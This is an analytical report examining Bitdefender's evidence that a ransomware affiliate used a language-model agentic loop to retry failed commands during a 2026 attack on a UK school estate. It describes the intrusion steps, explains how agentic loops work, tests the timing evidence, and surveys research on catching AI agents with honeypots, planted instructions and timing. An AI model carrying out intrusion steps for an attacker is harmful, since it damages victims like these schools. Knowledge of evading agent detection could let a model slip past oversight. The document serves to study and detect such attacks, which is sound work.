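# Bitdefender's evidence of AI use in the 3AM ransomware attack on UK schools

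## The September 2026 attack and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026 a criminal working with the 3AM ransomware group broke into the network of a group of UK schools, copied out financial files and encrypted 37 machines. The security company Bitdefender investigated and published its findings on 3 November 2026. Marius Baciu, in *3AM Hits European Schools*, described the intrusion as a hybrid in which some parts appeared to have been carried out by a person at a keyboard and others by a language model that read the result of each command and tried again. The evidence for this is what the attacker typed, in what order and how fast. Some of it looks weaker, and some stronger, when compared with how such attacks went before anyone suspected AI in them.

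### Ransomware as a service and the 3AM group

Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key, which the attacker offers to sell. Many attackers also steal data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it if the victim refuses to pay, which is called double extortion.

In ransomware as a service, a group maintains the encrypting program and the websites for negotiation and leaks. It supplies these to affiliates, criminals who break into networks and share the ransom with the group. Blackpoint Cyber's profile of 3AM, *ThreeAM Ransomware* (2025), says the group operates this way and lists double extortion as its method. Bitdefender saw only one affiliate at work in the school case, so evidence that this affiliate used a model would not show that the group's other affiliates do.

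Symantec's *3AM*, the first public report on the group, appeared in September 2023. It described an attack in which an affiliate tried to run LockBit, a better-known ransomware, on an organisation's network and switched to 3AM when security software blocked it. The attacker got 3AM onto three machines, but defences stopped it on two of them. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on the group adds that the news site BleepingComputer had known of the program since February 2023, which is why some accounts date 3AM seven months earlier than others.

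The name 3AM comes from ".threeamtime", the extension the program adds to the files it encrypts. It is a 64-bit Windows program written in Rust, and Symantec's analysis describes its steps in order. First it tries to stop many services, mostly those of backup and security products, and to delete Windows' backups of its own configuration. It also turns off Windows' recovery mode and clears event logs. Then it scans the disk, encrypts the files that match its criteria, deletes the originals and leaves a ransom note in each folder. Last, it tries to delete the snapshots from which Windows can restore earlier versions of files. The program does all of this without further instruction once somebody starts it, so speed and regularity at this stage of an attack don't indicate that a language model was used.

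It is less clear who runs 3AM. In 2023, Symantec could not tie its makers to any known organisation, though it noticed that some of the program's options resembled those of Conti, a large ransomware group that has disbanded. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist*, from May 2025, cites the security firm Intrinsec and others as saying that 3AM is a rebranding of the BlackSuit/Royal ransomware and has connections to one of Conti's core teams. Blackpoint Cyber calls the rebranding likely on one page, but on another, about the Conti link, it leaves open whether 3AM is a rebrand or the work of former members.

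Sophos had come to these questions through an attack it helped to contain in the first quarter of 2025, which is the best available comparison for the schools. The attacker signed an employee up to so many mailing lists that 24 unwanted emails arrived within three minutes, and phoned during the flood from what looked like the number of the organisation's IT department. The employee let the caller take over the computer through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. The attacker then started a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, with a backdoor already installed where the security software could not detect it. Five hours after the first compromise, the attacker was running commands on a server. The attacker went on to create a new administrator account, take control of a domain administrator's account, move to nine other machines, and copy about 868 gigabytes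 of data to a commercial cloud storage service. On the ninth day, the attacker found the one server without security software and launched 3AM from it against 88 computers. Sophos's software blocked the encryption on the machines it protected, and the damage was mostly limited to that one server.

Sophos's account contains nothing about AI, but the reliance on Windows' own tools, the new administrator accounts, the unprotected machine and the nine-day stay all recur in the attack on the schools eighteen months later. One episode is also relevant to the argument about retries, which are further attempts at a task after a command has failed. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-on, was blocking the attacker's remote sessions, and the attacker tried and failed to uninstall it in three different ways. One attempt used a task name from a Conti playbook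 that a disgruntled affiliate had leaked in 2021. So a 3AM affiliate was already switching methods after a failure, and borrowing from old playbooks, in a case where nobody proposed an AI model as the explanation. On its own, switching methods is therefore weak evidence of AI use in the schools attack, and the argument has to rest on the pace and details of the switching.

Schools are unusual victims for 3AM. Blackpoint Cyber counted 32 victims between October 2024 and September 2025, of which ten were in healthcare and two in education. Twenty-six of the 32 were in North America. RansomLook's *3am* page, which tracks what the group publishes, listed 96 posts by 29 August 2026, including three from that month. By that count 3AM is a fairly small operation, although leak sites tend to leave out victims who pay quickly. RansomLook's count stops before the school attack, so it doesn't show whether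 the group published the schools' files.

### The schools' network and the attacker's tools

A school estate is a group of schools whose computer networks are run by one organisation. Sharing networks this way saves money and staff, but a problem at one school can spread to the others. The Department for Education's *Active Learning Trust*, a case study of an unrelated ransomware attack, describes how staff found at 6:30 one July morning that they could not open their documents. A search found encrypted files at 10 sites, and several schools had lost access to their management and information system. The response took the next nine days.

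Networks like these commonly rely on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for keeping track of accounts and computers. A domain is one such directory under one administration. A domain administrator can log on almost anywhere in it and change almost anything, which makes that account the one an intruder most wants. The estate in the 2026 attack had several separate domains, and an account from one domain ordinarily has no standing in another. A domain trust removes that barrier: it is a configured link that lets accounts from one domain log on in the other. (The term has no connection with the academy trusts that run many English schools.)

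Attackers who live off the land use tools already installed on the victim's machines instead of bringing their own malware. The two that matter most here are PowerShell and Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI). PowerShell is a command line and scripting language that comes with Windows, and administrators use it to automate routine jobs. WMI is the built-in interface for running commands on other machines, and an older program called wmic gives access to it from the command line. A school technician might use any of these on an ordinary day, so a defender cannot treat every use as a sign of an attack.

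Tools of this kind are common in serious attacks. An earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, which Baciu cites, found them in 84% of high-severity attacks. Four of the five most abused tools in that analysis were also used in the attack on the schools. The choice of tools is therefore not evidence for or against the use of AI.

Baciu lists a handful of public tools, none of them new, that the attacker brought in. They include Mimikatz, which extracts passwords and other credentials from Windows machines, a remote-execution tool in the style of the Impacket toolkit, and a published script for Veeam. Baciu's statement that the whole operation, apart from the encryptor, used legitimate built-in tools is therefore slightly too strong. Woollacott (2026) repeats it in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

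Veeam is widely used backup software, which copies an organisation's servers so that they can be restored after a failure. Backup software must log on to the servers to copy them, so it usually stores passwords for powerful accounts. An intruder who controls it gains those passwords and a chance to destroy the backups the victim needs to recover.

### From 10 to 19 September

The day-by-day account comes from *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), an Infosecurity Magazine article that draws on Bitdefender's investigation.

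Bitdefender's researchers could not determine how the attacker first got in. The earliest recorded activity is on 10 September, when the attacker was already inside and taking stored credentials from the estate's backup system. The attacker decrypted them with the Data Protection API, the Windows function that programs use to protect saved secrets. Windows normally unlocks such secrets only for the user or machine that saved them, so the attacker probably had considerable control of the backup server by then. The break-in must have happened earlier, whether by hours or by weeks. Blackpoint Cyber lists valid accounts, software vulnerabilities and the deception of staff as 3AM's ways in. Any of these would fit, and Coker reports nothing that favours one over another. Nobody can therefore say whether an AI model helped the attacker get into the network, and Bitdefender's judgement about AI use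 covers only what happened afterwards.

On 12 and 13 September the attacker tested connections to other computers from a machine where SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, was running the commands. A database program normally has little reason to start such commands, so the attacker had presumably gained control of the machine through it. Using stolen administrator credentials, the attacker repeatedly sent a command to WMI on the target, received the output and chose the next command. Coker leaves open whether a person or a model read the output and chose the commands. The retries on 13 September, some less than a minute apart, are a large part of Bitdefender's case for a model.

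On 14 September, the attacker moved on to keeping access, running Mimikatz and creating two new domain administrator accounts, each by a different method. The second account was presumably a backup, since a defender who finds and deletes one may stop looking.

Coker describes the data theft next, without giving a date. The attacker used robocopy, a copying tool included with Windows, to gather 40 finance-related files, then sent them over web traffic to a server the attacker controlled. The attacker also used the Windows registry, the system's database of settings, as a channel for moving data, which the researchers considered unusual and worth looking for when defending a system. Coker dates no events to the four days from 15 to 18 September.

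On 19 September the attacker joined three of the estate's domains with two-way trusts, which let accounts on each side log on to the other, and extended the backdoor account's access across the estate. This took about three hours, and Bitdefender regards it as the clearest example of the work it attributes to a model. The attacker then used one unmanaged machine, meaning one outside the estate's security monitoring, to reach 50 others and try to remove their endpoint detection and response software, which watches each computer for suspicious activity and can block it. The attacker went on to encrypt 37 of the 50 machines. Coker's article has "decrypting" at this point, an obvious slip, since its opening says the machines were encrypted.

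A German account of the same investigation differs in small ways. Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, mentions one rogue administrator account where Coker has two, and says the data was stolen after the move between domains. Coker's version is more specific and dates most steps, so it is the better guide to the sequence. Ladner adds that the attackers deleted system-state backups, the copies Windows keeps of its own configuration. They may not have decided to do this separately, since Symantec found in 2023 that the 3AM program attempts this deletion whenever it runs.

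### How many machines, and how many schools

The coverage agrees that 37 machines were encrypted but differs on how many were involved overall. Coker reports that the attacker reached 50 machines, while Ladner reports that about 47 systems were affected across several domains. The two may be counting different things, but it is hard to say what. If "affected" meant encrypted, Ladner's number would be 37, and if it meant every machine the attacker reached, it should be at least 50. It could mean something in between, such as machines on which the attacker tried to run the encryptor, or one article could be wrong. On either figure, roughly three-quarters or more of the machines were encrypted, and between 10 and 13 were not. The 2025 attacker targeted 88 computers but damaged little beyond the one used to launch the attack.

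News reports also disagree about the victim. Woollacott's headline refers to attacks on "schools". *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single school with three compromised networks, presumably the three domains. *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (Ahmed, 2026) describes one school estate, but its picture caption omits the word "systems" and so seems to report 37 schools, when 37 is the number of machines.

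Much of the confusion comes from Bitdefender's own wording. Baciu's title refers to "European Schools", the summary beneath it describes an estate in the UK from which the attacker reached other schools, and the body refers to "a school in the UK". These descriptions are consistent if the attacker entered at one school and moved through the new trusts to others in the same estate. There would then be one intrusion and one victim organisation, with more than one school involved. The number of schools remains unclear even though there were three domains, because a school can have more than one domain and several schools can share one.

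All these articles report the same investigation, so their agreement on 37 supports the figure less than independent reports would. Coker quotes no school, local authority or government body, and does not report a ransom demand, a payment or how long the schools went without their systems. The public account of both the damage and the use of AI depends on Bitdefender's own statements.

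## What Bitdefender claims and what it could not see

Baciu sorts attacks that involve AI into three categories and calls the attack on the schools a hybrid because it did not fit any one of them.

### Bitdefender's three categories

In an AI-generated attack, a language model writes the malware itself, often in large quantities. Bitdefender's example is APT36, a Pakistan-based group that mainly spies on the Indian government and its embassies. In *APT36*, Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the group was producing new malware every day, some of it in little-used programming languages that security products are worse at recognising. They called it "vibeware" and judged its quality poor. One program meant to steal browser passwords still had a template placeholder in place of the attackers' server address, so it could not have sent anything back.

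In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. An example is SilkParasite, an espionage campaign against governments in Central Asia. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes seven families of remote-access malware. Most of the malware was carefully engineered, but one finished program still contained test code, and another had an encryption key set to "change_this_key".

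In an AI-operated attack, a model carries out the intrusion and chooses each command based on the output of the last one. Baciu gives no earlier Bitdefender example of this category. The security firm Sysdig claims that a ransomware operation it calls JadePuffer was one, although IT Pro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* points out that the operation still needed a person.

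In these terms the attack on the schools was AI-operated in part, and the rest was an ordinary intrusion.

None of the three categories covers a criminal who runs an intrusion by hand using commands that a chatbot wrote, and that gap matters for this case. As Baciu explains, the first two categories are about how attackers make malware, while the third is about who or what runs the attack. Such an intrusion would involve no AI-built malware and no model in control.

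Who wrote the commands and who ran them are separate questions. A command is model-written if its text came from a language model, whoever ran it. A stretch of an intrusion is model-run if a model chose and issued the next command without a person in between. By these definitions, APT36's malware was model-written, but its intrusions were not model-run. Schipor and colleagues found that people still did the hacking, and took a typing error in one recovered command as a sign that a person was involved.

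### How an agentic loop works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot run a command on a school's server by itself. It needs a program to pass its text to the server and bring back the result. The arrangement is called an agentic loop, and in outline it works like this:

1. A person gives the program a goal, such as getting one computer to accept commands from another.
2. The program sends the model the goal, along with a record of what it has tried so far.
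3. The model replies with a command.
4. The program runs the command on the target and collects the output, including any error message.
5. The program adds the command and its output to the record, then goes back to step 2.

The loop stops when the model's output indicates success, the program reaches a set limit, or the person steps in. The record is necessary because a model ordinarily keeps no memory between requests. Without the record, the model could keep generating the same failed command.

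The model can often tell from an error message what went wrong and use that in its next attempt. That attempt can follow soon after the failure because nobody has to read the output first. Baciu thinks a person in the schools attack chose each task and left the retries to a loop like this.

A person can also do the program's job by copying each error message into a chatbot and pasting the answer back. The school's computers could then receive the same commands in the same order, though the timing might differ and the person might make a copying mistake.

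### What Bitdefender recorded and what it inferred

Bitdefender's evidence is the attacker's commands, their order and their times. Baciu reports that the attacker followed failed commands with new attempts within two minutes, used connection settings for the backup software that contradict its manual, and saved numbered versions of the same script. He also reports that the attacker created the domain trusts and then ran diagnostic checks. Anyone with the same logs could confirm or correct these points.

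Other statements in the article are inferences from that record. Baciu expects that a person rewriting a command by hand would have taken noticeably longer than the attacker did. He treats the wrong connection settings as typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual, a mistake he associates with language models. He also says that the short gaps between retries and longer gaps between tasks fit a person choosing the tasks and a model handling the retries. These inferences are plausible, but they depend on assumptions about how people and models behave, which the logs cannot confirm.

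Baciu describes one statement, that setting up domain trusts is the kind of work that suits a model, as "interpretation and not a finding". The caution is justified because repetitive configuration also suits a patient administrator with a checklist, so the statement would be true even if the attacker had used no AI. The inferences about the retries deserve the same label, because Bitdefender did not observe a model at work there either.

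The article acknowledges that the investigators had no access to the machine the attacker worked from. They therefore could not tell which model the attacker used, whether it ran locally or remotely, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the attacker's software on the school network.

The last of these limits is the most important. Baciu defines an agentic loop as a program that passes results to a model and runs what the model returns. If a person passed the results instead, there was no loop, and the words "Part Agentic Loop" in the article's title would be wrong. A model would have written commands for the attack but not run any part of it. The caveat also assumes that a language model was involved, since it refers to "the language model itself".

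It would also help to know where the model ran. If the attacker used a commercial service, the provider might have records of the session. A model running on the attacker's own computer would probably leave records only there.

Investigators do sometimes get such records. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed logs that Cisco's research group Talos had collected from attackers' own machines. The logs contained the prompts the attackers had typed into AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Similar logs could settle most of the questions about the attack on the schools.

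Bitdefender's earlier cases show how much an attacker's files can add to the evidence. Schipor and colleagues called their evidence of AI use by APT36 "conclusive", largely because the group's project files contained traces of code editors with built-in AI. For SilkParasite, where the code contained only weak signs of AI use, Zugec had medium confidence and said that no single trace in the code was conclusive. The clearest sign of AI in that campaign was a phishing document, which was not part of the malware. In the schools case Bitdefender had no project files and no custom malware except the encryptor, so on the same scale its claim that a model ran a stretch of the attack should rank no higher than medium.

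### How the press reported the claim

News coverage mostly made the claim stronger. Baciu calls the attack "the first case of this kind we have investigated", a claim about Bitdefender's own casework. Coker quotes the company as calling it the first such case "that we have documented in Europe". The two statements are compatible, though the second leaves room for earlier cases elsewhere. Ladner reports that Bitdefender considers it the first attack of its kind in Europe, without limiting this to cases the company had worked on. Woollacott quotes only the words "first case of this kind", which a reader could easily take to mean the first anywhere.

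The largest change concerns speed. Baciu says a person writing the new command by hand would be expected to take longer. Ladner says only AI agents could have analysed the error messages and changed the configuration so quickly. Ladner's version rules out a person, while Baciu's only expects a person to be slower. It also omits "by hand", which matters because a person who already had the new command in a file would not need to write it. It is unclear whether the stronger wording came from Ladner or from Bitdefender's material.

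Coker's article is less consistent. It says in one place that either a person or a model read the output of the commands, and in another that the speed of the rewrite indicates that an AI agent wrote them. Coker also reports Bitdefender as saying that the work on the trusts suits a hybrid approach because the fix comes from "a human reading the error". In that passage, Baciu says that a model suits the work because the fix comes from reading an error and trying again, and he doesn't mention a human.

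The writers differ in how much doubt they express. Woollacott writes of "AI-automated attacks" and of attackers who "rely heavily on AI". Ofonagoro uses "AI-assisted" in the headline but only "signs of possible AI use" in the summary. Ahmed is the most careful, using "suspected" in the headline and describing possible AI-assisted troubleshooting in the summary, which is about as much as the timing can support. Bitdefender uses "AI-assisted" to describe engineers using AI to build their tools, but neither Ofonagoro nor Ahmed uses the term that way.

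### Bitdefender's commercial interest

Bitdefender sells security software and monitoring services that defend against intrusions like this one. One recommendation Coker reports is to install an endpoint agent, a type of security program Bitdefender sells, on every machine. The advice is still sensible, because the attacker launched the last stage from an unmonitored computer.

This interest probably affects the article's emphasis more than the recorded data. A security company would take a serious risk by inventing timestamps, and Baciu volunteers caveats that weaken his headline. His colleagues don't routinely exaggerate AI either. Schipor and colleagues called APT36's output mediocre, and Zugec wrote that malware as good as SilkParasite's was still the work of human professionals.

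Coker quotes Bitdefender as saying the attack shows "that the hybrid approach works" and predicting more such attacks in 2027. In both statements, Bitdefender treats the hybrid as established, but the evidence in the article is not strong enough to establish that.

The published commands may also be unrepresentative. Bitdefender chose them, and researchers who suspect AI may, in good faith, pick the stretches that look most like it. Outsiders would need the full log to check how typical those stretches were.

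### Four possible explanations

At least four explanations could account for the commands Bitdefender recorded. They differ in what happened after a command failed.

| Explanation | After a command failed | Model-written text? | Model-run intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with notes and ready-made scripts | The person tried another method from the notes | Only if a model wrote the notes or scripts beforehand | No |
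| Conventional automation | A program tried the next method on a fixed list | Only if a model wrote the program or list beforehand | No |
| A person pasting a chatbot's answers | The person gave the error to a chatbot and ran its reply | Yes | No |
| An agentic loop | A program gave the error to a model and ran its reply | Yes | Yes |

The 3AM affiliate that Sophos investigated in 2025 is a precedent for the first explanation. Conventional automation can be as fast as a model, or faster, but it can only try what its author prepared in advance. If the attacker's changes responded to the details of an unexpected error, a fixed list of prepared attempts is a poor explanation for them.

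Mistakes and habits of style in the commands are evidence about who wrote them. But even proof that a model wrote every line would not show whether a person pasted in its answers or an agentic loop ran them. Timing is better evidence of that, though a quick person with a chatbot open in another window might be hard to tell from a loop.

Some arrangements fall between the last two rows. For example, an agent program can ask its user to approve each command before running it. The model would then do nearly all the work, but the intrusion would not count as model-run in the strict sense because a person approved each command. The explanations can also be combined, as in Bitdefender's hybrid or when a person uses prepared scripts on one day and a loop on another.

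An attacker who pastes a model's answers has to be present for every command, which limits how many victims one person can work on at a time. With a loop, the same person could set the model a task on one network and work on another while it retries. Bitdefender's argument that hybrid attacks make economic sense depends largely on this saving of labour, so it is much weaker if the attacker was pasting.

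## The timing of the retried commands

Bitdefender's case for an agentic loop starts from four commands that the attacker sent within two minutes and 17 seconds on 13 September. According to Baciu, the attacker ran a PowerShell command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds, the attacker tried it with one function call changed, and 47 seconds after that switched from PowerShell to wmic. Baciu doubts that a person wrote the new version by hand, because rewriting the command for a different tool took no longer than changing one call.

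Baciu reports the same pattern across nine retries. Each came 40 to 101 seconds after the previous attempt, regardless of how much the command changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes. The commands before the 13 September retries were simpler and came two to sixteen minutes apart, which Baciu considers the pace of someone reading output and deciding what to do. He bases his division of the work between a person and a model on this contrast. Coker writes of the "next nine" retries, which implies that they all followed the four commands above. Baciu's wording could also include those commands in the nine, so there may be nine delays in all or as many as twelve.

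### What has to happen in 47 seconds

The delay between two commands covers every step from running the first to sending the second. The table gives rough times, in seconds, for each step when the new command has 300 characters. These times are illustrative assumptions, not measurements from the school attack. Every column assumes that running the command and returning its output takes 15 seconds. The person types 60 words a minute, or about five characters a second. The loop's ten seconds of writing include eight for any reasoning the model generates first and two for the command.

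| Step | Person types the command | Person pastes a prepared command | Person pastes a chatbot's answer | Agentic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command runs and output returns | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reading the output, or passing it to a model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Writing or finding the next command | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sending it | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 86 | 36 | 40 | 28 |

On these figures, a person typing the whole command would need nearly twice the 47 seconds. The other totals are all under 47 seconds, and pasting a long command takes about as long as pasting a short one. The speed of the rewrite is therefore decent evidence against a person composing a long command from scratch, but not against a person pasting one or against conventional automation, which can send its next command after whatever pause its author chose.

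Even the argument that the attacker didn't type the command depends on how long the command was. In the first column, everything except the writing takes 26 seconds, which leaves 21 of the 47 seconds for typing, enough for about 105 characters. The attacker could also have kept most of the old command and changed only the part that launched it. Sophos found that the 3AM attacker of 2025 had used wmic to run PowerShell on a server, so at least one affiliate already used that combination and may have had it saved in a file.

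The loop's total is also noticeably shorter than the fastest of the nine retries. In the JadePuffer attack, an agent diagnosed a failed login, rebuilt the account and confirmed access in about 31 seconds, according to the security company Trend Micro. A loop can be slower than that for many reasons, such as a model that reasons at length or a person who approves each command. But the retries in the school attack were fast only compared with someone typing, and were rather slow for an AI agent.

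### The unchanged repeat and the effect of a slow connection

The 41-second delay before the unchanged repeat is probably the most informative of the three. A person can rerun the previous command with a keystroke or two, so if a person did it, they spent nearly all of that time waiting, reading or deciding. If those steps took equally long before each later attempt, altering the call added eight seconds and switching to wmic added six. A person could paste a prepared command in six seconds but could not type a new one.

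A loop would produce near-equal delays without any such coincidence. A model ordinarily generates the whole command again even when it changes nothing, so a repeat takes about as long as a rewrite. A repeat would also take about as long as a rewrite for a person who consulted a chatbot before every attempt, including the repeat.

This subtraction assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the attacker waited first and wrote afterwards. If the connection was slow, or the target did not respond, each command might have hung for about 40 seconds before failing. An attacker who suspected a failure could have prepared the wmic version during the wait and sent it as soon as the error arrived. The software on the school network might also have collected new commands only at set intervals, as remote-control malware often does. A command that took five seconds to write and one that took 35 could then have gone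 out at the same moment.

A slow connection can help or hurt Bitdefender's argument. If the attacker had to see a command's output before writing the next one, a long wait leaves less time for typing, so it is less likely that the attacker typed the command by hand. If the attacker wrote during the wait, we can't tell how long the writing took, and they could plausibly have typed it. A log of when each command ended, not just when it began, would do much to settle this. If the wmic command began two seconds after the previous one failed, the attacker must have had it ready or nearly ready.

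A minimum delay would not by itself point to a person, because agent programs have waiting times too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) identify such programs partly by the time limits they place on commands. A loop that waited 35 seconds for a reply before treating the command as failed could also produce a minimum delay of about 40 seconds.

The repeated command is ambiguous evidence too. People rerun a failed command to see whether the fault was temporary, a model may do the same, and ordinary scripts do it constantly. The sequence on 13 September was a repeat, then a small variation, then a different tool, which a competent programmer might put in a fixed list of fallbacks. The content of the error messages would be better evidence than the timing for ruling out conventional automation.

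### How much nine retries can establish

Baciu said that the delay stayed in the same range whatever the size of the change, which amounts to a claim about correlation. The correlation coefficient, r, ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when two quantities have no linear relation. Suppose the investigators had scored the size of each of nine changes, compared the scores with the delays and found that r was exactly zero.

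The usual way to put a margin of error on r is Fisher's transformation, z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. With nine pairs, the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of zero, from −0.80 to 0.80. The corresponding interval for r is about −0.66 to 0.66.

A true correlation of 0.66 would be strong, with the size of the change accounting for about 44% of the variation in delay. So even if the measured correlation across nine retries were exactly zero, the attacker could still have usually taken much longer over larger changes. Narrowing the interval to 0.2 on either side would require about 97 retries. The calculation also treats the retries as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty, because attempts at the same problem on the same machine are likely to share causes of delay.

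The spread of the delays is another reason for caution. The slowest retry took 61 seconds longer than the fastest, which is enough time for a person to type about 300 characters at five characters a second. Some of the nine retries could therefore have involved a fair amount of typing.

Finding no relation between delay and size of change in nine retries does not establish that there was none. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) gives a similar warning about its comparison of browser agents designed to pass as people with just 11 human sessions: a non-significant difference in so small a sample does not establish that the agents behave like humans.

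### Sorting retries from new tasks

The difference in timing between the retries and the earlier commands looks more robust. The longest retry delay was 101 seconds and the shortest interval between earlier commands was about two minutes, so the ranges don't overlap. However, the earlier commands were simpler and belonged to a different stage of the work. The comparison also depends on how the investigators decided what counted as a retry.

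Suppose a command to reach a server fails, and the attacker spends eight minutes looking at something else before trying to reach the same server by another method. The second attempt is a retry because it has the same purpose. But an investigator who has already noticed a run of quick retries might classify it as a new task because it came so much later. Each such decision removes a slow retry from one group and adds a long delay to the other, so the sorting itself would produce part of the split between them. It would be safer for someone to sort the commands by purpose, with the times hidden, before anyone compares the delays.

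Even if the split survived this test, it would still fit a person working alone. Someone whose command has just failed can try again at once because the goal and the command are fresh in mind, whereas choosing a new task means reading back through the output and planning. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, saw something like this on a platform where people practise attacks on language models. Manual sessions had irregular gaps, with "thinking periods" in which users studied a response before trying again. Mixed sessions alternated between stretches of manual work and automation. Bitdefender reads the school attack as mixed, but with so few commands it would be hard to tell a mixed session from manual work with uneven pauses.

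The division of labour that Bitdefender infers is at least common. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission) eight hours on a test network with an AI coding agent. All 20 handed the overall task to the agent at the start, but they then intervened 1,131 times in total, and 48% of those interventions specified the next step. On average, each person intervened every eight and a half minutes. This is within the range of two to sixteen minutes seen in the school attack, but the match may be a coincidence, because Yu and colleagues counted messages to the agent, not commands arriving at a target.

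In their survey, only 8.8% of the 159 testers who used language models in their work relied mainly on a conversational chatbot, and the rest used some kind of agent. If criminals have similar habits, and a model was involved at all, an agent loop is more likely than a person pasting from a chatbot. But their habits may not be similar, since the survey covered people with penetration testing experience, not ransomware affiliates. The argument also rests on what is usual, and the recorded delays add little to it.

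### Research on recognising AI agents by their timing

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early attempt to catch AI agents attacking real servers. The researchers, from Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, ran deliberately vulnerable servers, known as honeypots, on the public internet for about three months. They planted instructions in the servers' text that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. Because people could also read and follow the instructions, the researchers used response times to tell models from people.

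In preliminary tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Reworr and Volkov's honeypots recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts, eight of which looked like possible AI agents. In one of those eight cases, the gaps between commands often exceeded ten seconds, and Reworr and Volkov thought the attacker was more likely human. By that standard, all nine of the 3AM retries look as if a human made them, or at least relayed them.

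The standard doesn't transfer well, though. Many later models reason at length before answering, and the results of commands sent through a school's network may take much longer to return than replies from a honeypot. Reworr and Volkov also caution that their method has had little testing. They could not calculate an error rate for the public trial because nobody knew who was behind the attacks. Most of the ordinary bots they recorded also replied within 1.7 seconds, so although speed could help distinguish machines from people, it could not show whether a machine was running a language model or a conventional script.

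Bitdefender relies less on speed than on rhythm, with quick retries separated by longer pauses. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on web browsing. They expected agents to pause while the model worked and then act in a burst, and they designed four timing measures to capture this. Their data included 1,025 sessions of Anthropic's Claude operating a browser, along with recorded human sessions and simulated bots. They could still recognise every agent without any of the four measures. They did so from the way browser automation generates events, such as clicks with no preceding mouse movement, which has no equivalent in a log of text commands.

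In the same study, error rates depended heavily on the categories a detector had. Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to tell people from bots, then tested them on the agents. Three classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent session, but only because of incidental features such as missing scroll events. Detectors with a separate category for agents also caught them all, though this was in a controlled benchmark where the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles. A person who relays a chatbot's answers would not fit neatly into the human, bot or agent category.

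Mulla and colleagues had a harder task because the users in their 19,823 real sessions had not said whether they were using automation. The regularity of the timing was the third strongest sign in their classifier, after the number of requests and the variety of network addresses. They then asked two language models to judge the likely cases. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions automated and GPT-4o labelled 881. Mulla and colleagues accept that they probably mislabelled some people who worked at a regular pace. An investigator could make the same mistake about the school attacker, who may simply have been methodical. Their "automated" category also includes scripts that don't use a language model.

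Timing is more useful for identifying which model is behind a session already known to come from an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded 14 models as they searched for information and shopped on live websites. They evaluated a classifier by its F1 score for each model, which combines the share of that model's sessions it finds with the share of its identifications that are right. The scores ranged from 45.4% to 96.1%, against about 7% for guessing, and the most useful clues were the intervals between actions.

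But when Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a classifier on agents in a different harness (the program that connects a model to its tools), its accuracy fell almost to chance. Adding random delays also reduced accuracy substantially, although retraining the classifier on the delayed sessions recovered most of the loss. A model therefore has no fixed pace that an investigator could look up. Bitdefender knew neither the model nor the harness, if there was one, so it had nothing to compare the delays of 40 to 101 seconds with. For web traffic in general, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), it is still unclear whether agents show patterns distinct from those of both people and traditional bots.

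Reworr's later work with Pasquini and colleagues relies much less on passive timing. They built honeypot services that required an attacker to write something, such as a record explaining a change, before providing what looked like valuable credentials. Some also prompted the agent to name its model, and many agents did. The method combined these declarations with writing style to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Separate tests of how the attacker's software handled delays and masked passwords identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs. A school's servers would not normally contain such traps.

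Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method, called Trace, that needs only the shell commands an agent runs on a honeypot. It identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, but it chose among only seven models, all attacking in a single practice scenario, and every session came from an agent. Bitdefender also has this kind of evidence, in the text of the commands and scripts the attacker ran.

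## Errors and habits of style in the commands and scripts

Bitdefender's other evidence that the attackers used an AI model is the text of the commands and scripts. In one sentence, Baciu lists four signs that he calls "the usual tells of a model": a call to the Veeam backup software with connection details that contradict Veeam's documentation, confirmation files, output that labels itself, and numbered revisions of the same script. He includes no samples. The signs' value as evidence depends on how often people do the same things, and he gives no figures for how often each appears in ordinary intrusions.

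The attacker's public tools, none of which Baciu considers novel, included a published Veeam script. Other intruders have used similar scripts, including one described in The DFIR Report's *Blurring the Lines* (2025) who ran a PowerShell script on a backup server to retrieve Veeam credentials. Any labels or mistakes in a published script come from whoever wrote it and don't show how a later attacker works. The four signs are therefore evidence of AI use in this attack only if they appear in text produced for it, and Baciu's list doesn't show whether any of them came from the published script.

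### The call to the Veeam software

Veeam has a REST API, a web interface through which other programs can control it. The attacker's call to this API used the wrong port (the number that directs a connection to a particular program on a computer) and the wrong login method. Baciu thinks whoever wrote the call was working from memory.

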